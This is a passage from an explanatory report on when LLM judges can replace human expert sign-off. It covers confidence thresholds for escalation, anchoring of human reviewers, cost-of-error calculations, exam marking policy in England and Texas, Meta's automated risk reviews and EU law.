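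Fiedler found that in the biology data, a comparison using shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, sharing error rates could be worse than making no correction. He therefore recommends first labelling some answers from each model and comparing the judge's quality across models. This check reduces the saving.

According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that developers choose which items to label without regard to earlier results. A site that ranks chatbots may break this assumption by asking users for more votes on the most closely matched pairs. The paper extends the method to rankings built from votes collected this way.

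### Setting a threshold for escalation

Even when the average is right, 109 of the 800 approved answers can be bad, so anyone who acts on single verdicts needs to know which ones to trust. One approach is to keep only the judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Guessing a confidence threshold, such as 90%, doesn't work well because models are often overconfident.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to use labelled items to set a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose the website's owner wants the judge to agree with the inspectors on at least 90% of the verdicts she keeps, and has 500 labelled comparisons:

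1. Record the judge's verdict and its confidence on each of the 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, and count how often the judge disagrees with the inspectors on the verdicts above it.
3. Calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given that number of verdicts.
4. If this upper limit is no more than 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
5. Stop when the limit goes above 10%, and use the last threshold that passed.

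The invented figures below show the last stages of the search. The true rate will exceed the upper limit only 10% of the time.

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 21 | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The owner would choose 0.90 because, although the observed rate at 0.85 is below 10%, the true rate might not be. She would keep the judge's verdict on about 40% of future comparisons and send the other 60% to the inspectors.

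Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way meets its target with a probability of at least 90%, or another level the user sets. The proof holds for any confidence measure, but with a bad one, few verdicts score above the threshold. If a judge is often confidently wrong, the limit stays above 10% even at the highest threshold, and every item goes to a person. This method is safer than relying on repeated runs or on a unanimous jury.

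GPT-4's confidence in its verdicts was far too high, whether measured by the probability it gave its chosen answer or by the confidence it stated in words. Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by showing the model a few example preferences from one real annotator, asking for a verdict, and repeating this for five annotators. Confidence was low if the five verdicts disagreed. This halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual rate of agreement with people.

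They also arranged three models from cheapest to most expensive and passed an item to the next model only if the previous one wasn't confident enough. With 500 labelled summaries and a target of 90% agreement, the models judged 55.7% of the items and left the rest to people. This method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever it gave at least 90% probability covered 89.6% of the items but met the target in only 42% of splits.

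GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena comparisons. The three models together judged 79.1% of the items and reached 80% agreement on those. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of these judgments. The share of work left for humans therefore depends heavily on the agreement target as well as the judge. These models are old, and a stronger judge should be able to handle more items at the same target.

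Studies from 2026 try to keep more of the verdicts or make better use of the uncertain ones:

- *SCOPE* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted pairwise verdicts and combines the judge's preferences from both answer orders when it measures confidence. A judge that is sure of an answer only because it comes first therefore no longer looks confident.
- *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items to a second mode of judging before giving up on them. It accepts more verdicts than a single mode does, and the error rate among them stayed at or below the target in every set-up tested. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and it doesn't yet cover subjective grading.
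- *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among several answers. It produces a shortlist that contains the human favourite with high probability, and picks a winner only when it can certify the choice. An expert who gets a shortlist of two out of eight answers has much less to read.

### What breaks the guarantee

The threshold holds only for items like those the experts labelled. A hospital that sets it on letters from its surgical wards has no guarantee for letters from psychiatry. The judge's confidence scores may be just as high there but its errors more frequent, because the letters depend on information the judge lacks. A new threshold is also needed after a change to the model version, the prompt or the way people write, for example if staff learn which phrases raise the judge's confidence scores and start using them.

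Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average error rate. If the judge keeps its verdicts on 5,570 of 10,000 letters at a 90% target, up to 557 of those verdicts may contradict the experts. Those mistakes could be the most dangerous ones or fall mostly on one group of patients. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the people who supplied the labels, so if they were users who prefer confident answers, the judge will reliably reproduce that preference.

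If the judge escalates only the letters on which it has low confidence, the experts never see its confident mistakes. A hospital can guard against this by also sending them a random sample of the letters that the judge decided itself. In a sample of 200, a judge that still meets a 90% agreement target should disagree with the experts on about 20 letters or fewer. If agreement has fallen to 80%, they will disagree on about 40, which is easy to tell apart from 20.

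## What human sign-off adds and which tasks can do without it

A labelled sample shows how often a model judge's verdicts match an expert's, but it records only verdicts. The cooking website's inspector also asked who reads the page and would have to answer for her approval, and a reader who thinks she got it wrong can ask her to look again. This contradicts the fourth premise of the argument for replacement, that the expert supplies only verdicts. What the website loses by replacing her depends on whether a model can do any of these things, and on whether she really does them.

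### What an expert can supply besides a verdict

Language model judges have the best chance of replacing human reviewers in the search for rare, severe faults. They already find planted flaws in clinical trial reports far more often than human reviewers did. Faults that nobody has listed are harder to find. In an example from Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, a public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline.

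An LLM judge with a rubric about accuracy would probably pass that answer every time. Someone has to notice the problem before they can add deadlines to the rubric. Human reading is therefore most useful when a task is new, and reading a sample may be enough once experts stop finding kinds of fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

How much a model judge knows about the local case depends partly on what the developer shows it. A hospital can put a patient's records, including her allergies, in the prompt, but perhaps only the nurse who discharged her knows that she can't read the discharge letter. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, similarly argues that reviewers of new technology products need to understand who will use a product, in what context, and whom it will affect.

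Many human reviewers lack local knowledge too. Someone marking a state exam sees one answer and nothing about the pupil, and a contractor who approves discharge letters from another city has only the file that the model judge has. An organisation can ask its experts which of their recent decisions depended on something that wasn't in the file. If they can't name any, local knowledge is a weak reason to keep them as reviewers.

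Human sign-off adds a named expert whose reputation depends on each letter she approves. She has a reason to be careful, and the patient's family can ask her why she approved it. A language model can't be sued or lose a licence, and although the organisation using it can, that doesn't replace the named person. Under *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, from the English awarding body NCFE, assessors remain fully accountable for their marks even when AI tools help them. Accountability works only if reviewers have time to check. A doctor who has to approve 120 letters an hour has 30 seconds for each, and naming her as responsible gives the hospital someone to blame but doesn't make the letters safer.

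An appeal needs someone other than the original judge, because the same model will usually repeat its answer when asked again, as OPRAISE's essay markers did. *Using AI in marking* (2026), from England's exams regulator Ofqual, adds that AI explanations of a mark may be unreliable or unavailable, which makes the mark harder to challenge. An LLM judge can always write an explanation, but the student can't tell whether it describes what actually produced the mark.

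Still, an appeal doesn't require a human to have marked the work the first time. People can review only the contested cases, which takes far less time than reading everything. But this corrects only mistakes that hurt someone who can see them. A pupil whose mark is too high won't appeal, and a patient whose letter leaves out a dangerous drug interaction doesn't know there is anything to contest.

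### When the human signature is nominal

The points above apply when the expert examines the work. If she only glances at the model's recommendation and agrees, her sign-off adds little and may make people trust the result more than they should.

Tallam describes a controlled study, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which crowd workers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident and moved their choices towards the model's, an effect known as anchoring, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers scored the same model against the labels made with its suggestions, its performance rose.

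The participants were crowd workers, so the study is weaker evidence about physicians or examiners, who have firmer views. But if experts do defer to the judge, its scores will rise. Suppose an inspector working alone would disagree with the judge on 40 of 200 answers, an agreement rate of 80%. If she sees the judge's verdicts first and gives way on half of those 40, the rate rises to 90% although the judge hasn't improved. Labels collected this way would spoil every test in the previous section, so experts need to record their verdicts before they see the judge's.

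Anchoring also weakens human review as a safety check. Suppose a judge misses 10 dangerous letters in a batch. A doctor who reads the batch independently and catches nine in ten dangerous letters would miss about one of those 10. If the judge's approval reassures her so much that she catches only half of them, she would miss five.

People can also stop checking altogether when a system is usually right. A critic of automated exam marking quoted by The Austin Chronicle worries that this will happen over time. An organisation can test for it by adding letters with known faults to the doctor's queue and counting how many she stops. The result is also a fair baseline for the judge, because the judge would replace the review that actually happens, which may be much worse than the one described in the hospital's policy.

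*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, the trade body for digital assessment, argues that nobody should require AI to be perfect. Human markers tire, drift and contradict one another, which is why exam boards already use double marking, moderation and statistical monitoring. The paper is right about the standard, but it doesn't follow that exam boards can do without human markers. They dealt with unreliable markers by adding checks, and a model marker would need those checks as well.

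### Comparing the cost of mistakes with the cost of experts

Whether to let a judge sign off alone is partly a question of money. An expert costs more per item, and the judge may wrongly approve more items. The total cost of each is its price plus the losses from its wrong approvals:

expert's total = expert's price + expert's error rate × loss per wrong approval

judge's total = judge's price + judge's error rate × loss per wrong approval

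The error rate here is the share of all items that each wrongly approves. If the judge makes more such mistakes, its total is lower when

loss per wrong approval < (expert's price − judge's price) / (judge's error rate − expert's error rate)

In the Rwandan study of health workers' questions, clinicians were paid about $9.17 per answer and Claude cost about $0.12. Suppose Claude wrongly approves 3 percentage points more answers than the clinicians do (an invented figure). Claude is then the better choice if a wrong approval costs less than about $300 to put right, which is the $9.05 saved per answer divided by 0.03. Over 1,000 answers, the health service would save $9,050 and accept 30 extra wrong approvals, which would cost $3,000 to put right at $100 each or $30,000 at $1,000 each.

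The limit on what a mistake can cost before the expert becomes the better choice depends heavily on the gap between the judge's error rate and the expert's. At 1 point it is about $900, and at 10 points about $90. If the judge makes no more mistakes than the expert, there is no limit, and by this calculation the cheaper judge is better however expensive each mistake is. Measuring the gap precisely takes many labels. If clinicians wrongly approve 5% of answers and the judge 8%, with each tested on 200 answers, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 5 points. The true gap could be zero or 8 points, and at 8 points the limit falls to about $110. The labels must also come from something better than one clinician's opinion, such as a panel that looks up the facts, because otherwise the clinicians' own error rate can't be known.

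Escalating answers to clinicians reduces the saving but can also narrow the gap in error rates. If the judge escalates 20% of answers, its cost per answer rises to 0.12 + 0.2 × 9.17 = $1.95, and the saving falls to $7.22. If the gap stays at 3 points, the limit drops to about $240. If the clinicians catch enough of the judge's mistakes to narrow the gap to 1 point, the limit rises to about $720. Escalation is therefore worth its cost only if the judge escalates the answers it is likely to get wrong.

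### Where the calculation breaks down

The rule is not usable in practice when mistakes are rare and catastrophic. Suppose one kind of wrong approval leads to a death, and the health service values preventing a death at $5 million. Dividing $9.05 by $5 million gives a limit of about 1.8 extra mistakes of this kind per million answers. A test on 3,000 answers in which the judge makes none would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, which is more than 500 times that limit. Planted errors can show whether a judge recognises a known danger, but not how often unknown ones occur. Whether such a task can do without human sign-off therefore depends on whether someone can make the harm reversible or catch the mistake at a later stage.

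Under the rule, 30 mistakes spread over a year also count the same as 30 in one afternoon. If a hundred clinics have reviewers who each have a 1% chance per year of adopting a dangerous misconception, one clinic will be affected each year on average. If all the clinics use the same judge, and it has the same 1% chance, most years no clinic will be affected, but when the judge does fail, all hundred will be affected at once. The average is the same, but a health service can recall one clinic's patients much more easily than a hundred clinics'. England's qualifications system issues about 11 million certificates a year through some 240 awarding organisations, according to Ofqual (2024), so a fault in a marking model that several of them shared could affect a great many students before anyone noticed.

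Regular sampling limits how many faulty letters are approved before a doctor reads one. Suppose a new fault appears in some of the letters, and doctors read a random 2% of everything the judge approves. On average, the first faulty letter they read will be the 50th that the judge has approved. If they read 25%, it will be the fourth. These averages don't depend on how many letters a hospital sends, though a hospital that sends more will reach them sooner. They do assume that the doctor notices the fault when reading the letter.

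A company can also get the calculation wrong by leaving out losses that fall on other people. If a social network saves money on reviews and teenagers are harmed as a result, that harm belongs in the loss figure even though it never appears in the company's accounts.

### Exam marking in England and Texas

England and Texas take opposite positions on whether a machine can set a student's official mark. Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, and it repeated this in January 2026. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the rules define an assessor as "a person". Ofqual revised its policy paper on 16 July 2026, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports that the regulatory approach remains the same.

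Ofqual gives two kinds of reason for not letting AI be the sole marker, and better models would affect only one of them. The first is that AI marking can be biased, inaccurate and opaque. Evidence could show that these faults are small enough to accept, and Ofqual has said that more evidence might justify a sole AI marker. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said AI already cuts costs in the qualifications system but still makes mistakes when marking, particularly in cases the rules didn't anticipate. The second reason is that students spend years preparing on the understanding that trained people will mark their work. This objection would remain however closely AI agreed with human markers, though students' and employers' expectations could change.

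The ban on sole marking by AI still allows teachers to use it for help. In November 2026 Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), citing the Mail on Sunday, reported that the Joint Council for Qualifications, the exam boards' joint body, lets teachers use chatbots such as ChatGPT when they mark coursework. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school that bans the practice, objected that teachers have had no training in it and can use any chatbot. According to HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, the council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. Neither report mentions a requirement that teachers settle on a mark before seeing the chatbot's. Without one, teachers could anchor on the chatbot's mark, making the chatbot the primary marker in practice despite the council's rule.

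Texas lets the machine's mark stand for most answers on STAAR, its standardised school test. The process, set out in the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), has these steps:

1. Teachers agree on sample answers that illustrate each score, and the agency uses answers scored by people to train a scoring program for each question.
2. The agency tests the program on answers it hasn't processed. The program must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must be spread similarly to theirs.
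3. The program scores every answer written in English and calculates how confident it is in each score.
4. At least 25% of answers go to human scorers, as do unusual ones and those with low confidence. Where a person has scored an answer, that score counts.
5. A school district can pay for a human to rescore an answer. If the score changes, the agency waives the fee.

This is a specialised program trained on about 3,000 human-scored answers rather than an LLM given a prompt, but the safeguards would suit either. The test in step 2 applies the first premise directly, and comparing the spreads would catch the pull towards the middle that OPRAISE found in its essay marks. People score all the Spanish answers, which avoids assuming that the program's agreement with human scorers carries over to another language. The agency also told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring and rescores the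 affected answers if the program drifts away from human scores. It can do this because districts receive results only after testing is complete, which leaves time to correct mistakes before they cause harm.

The published process leaves open how the agency picks the 25% and whether borderline answers count towards it. If they do, the human scorers may see few of the answers that the program scored confidently but wrongly.

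The saving is large. The San Antonio Report found that the agency expected full human scoring to cost $15 million to $20 million after a redesign multiplied the number of written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and needed fewer than 2,000 the next year.

The accuracy of the marks is harder to establish. Dallas asked for human rescoring of thousands of tests, and about a third of those scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A district has little reason to pay for rescoring a test that was marked generously, so we can't assume the same share of all tests would go up. In a legal opinion, Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the program and a person agreed but not necessarily which was right. Having a panel score a random sample of tests without seeing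 the program's marks would have shown more.

Even the exam answers that look easiest to check, such as a typed number or word, need someone to audit their scores. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported in September that an annual review by content experts had changed scores on such answers in 11 districts and raised the state's ratings of nine schools and five districts. The program had graded none of these answers.

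### Product launches, software and European law

Meta has gone further with decisions that are much harder to check. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new features for risks such as breaches of privacy or harm to children. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision listing the risks and requirements, and then confirm that it had met the requirements. Humans would still review some cases, but no longer by default.

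Meta disputes that description. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, although the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that AI was making no risk decisions. He said that people wrote the rules in advance, and that human reviewers handled issues that were flagged or that the rules didn't cover. According to the current official account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, AI does the first pass in most cases, and experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

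The two accounts differ on how much the experts still see, and neither Protti nor Sherman gave an error rate. But moving the final check to the product team would matter even if the software were excellent. Before the change, a feature couldn't launch until risk assessors approved it. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking that missed significant risks. An independent judge with the power to stop a launch could be safer than human sign-off by people who want the launch.

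Software teams can set the boundary more precisely. GitHub, a code-hosting site, lets a project's owners block a change until a chosen number of people have approved it, and require approval from named people for particular files. A company could let a judge approve changes to help pages while an engineer still approves anything that handles payments. Automated tests don't settle whether a change is good, as METR's comparison with maintainers showed. A team can usually undo a bad change within minutes, but not a leak of customers' data.

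The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't require a person to approve each result. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate students' learning. These duties haven't started yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

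Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest it. This protects someone whose application a language model judge rejects, but it does little for a reader who follows bad advice that the model approved.

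### Sorting tasks by five features

Five features of a task largely determine whether it can do without human sign-off. A checkable answer makes the judge more likely to be right. Close agreement among experts lets an organisation measure the judge's errors against expert labels. A judge independent of the author is less likely to repeat the author's mistakes. How much error is tolerable depends on how serious a wrong approval would be and whether anyone can undo it. The entries below are typical cases, and an organisation's own version of a task may differ.

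| Task | Checkable answer | Expert agreement | Wrong approval | Judge independent of author | Expert labels | Who can sign off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking final answers in mathematics | Yes, with a reference | High | Cheap, reversible | Matters little | Easy to get | Judge |
| Labelling whether a chatbot refused a request | Yes | High | Cheap, reversible | Easy to arrange | Easy to get | Judge |
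| Comparing versions of a chatbot | Partly | Moderate | Cheap, reversible | Needs another model family | A few hundred suffice | Judge, with a corrected average |
| Checking that a letter lists a patient's medicines | Yes, against the record | High | Serious, reversible until sent | Easy to arrange | Obtainable | Judge for this check only |
| Approving routine code changes | Partly, with tests | Moderate | Usually reversible | Often not, if AI wrote the code | Past reviews | Judge, with sampling |
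| Marking exams that decide a student's future | Partly | Moderate | Serious, reversible on appeal | Yes, unless the student used AI | Plentiful | Examiner, or judge with rescoring and appeals |
| Refereeing a scientific paper | Rarely | Low | Slow to correct | Uncertain, as authors use AI too | Expensive | Editor, with AI as one referee |
| Approving a product that could harm users | Rarely | Unknown | Serious, hard to reverse | Doubtful if the same AI fills in the forms | Few | Independent expert |
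| Approving treatment advice for a patient | Partly | Low to moderate | Possibly fatal | Easy to arrange | Expensive | Clinician |

The harm a mistake would do can outweigh the other four features. If a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, that can rule out a judge even when the other four are favourable, because nobody can measure the judge's error rate closely enough. If a mistake would do little harm, a judge can be acceptable despite weaknesses elsewhere. For example, experts may disagree about which of two headlines is better, but if either would do, letting a judge pick one does the publisher almost no harm.

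When experts often disagree about which headline is better, the choice hardly matters, but when they often disagree about an exam near a grade boundary, a different examiner might have changed the student's result. Replacing one examiner with a language model could therefore leave the average student no worse off. The main reason to keep a human involved in exams is the student's right to an explanation and an appeal, and an exam board can provide both for contested marks without having people mark every script.

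Organisations can also change a task's features before deciding whether it needs human sign-off. Writing a reference answer makes work easier to check. Holding results back until someone has read a sample, as Texas can with its test scores, makes it possible to correct mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. A hospital can't hold back a discharge letter, because the patient needs it when she leaves.
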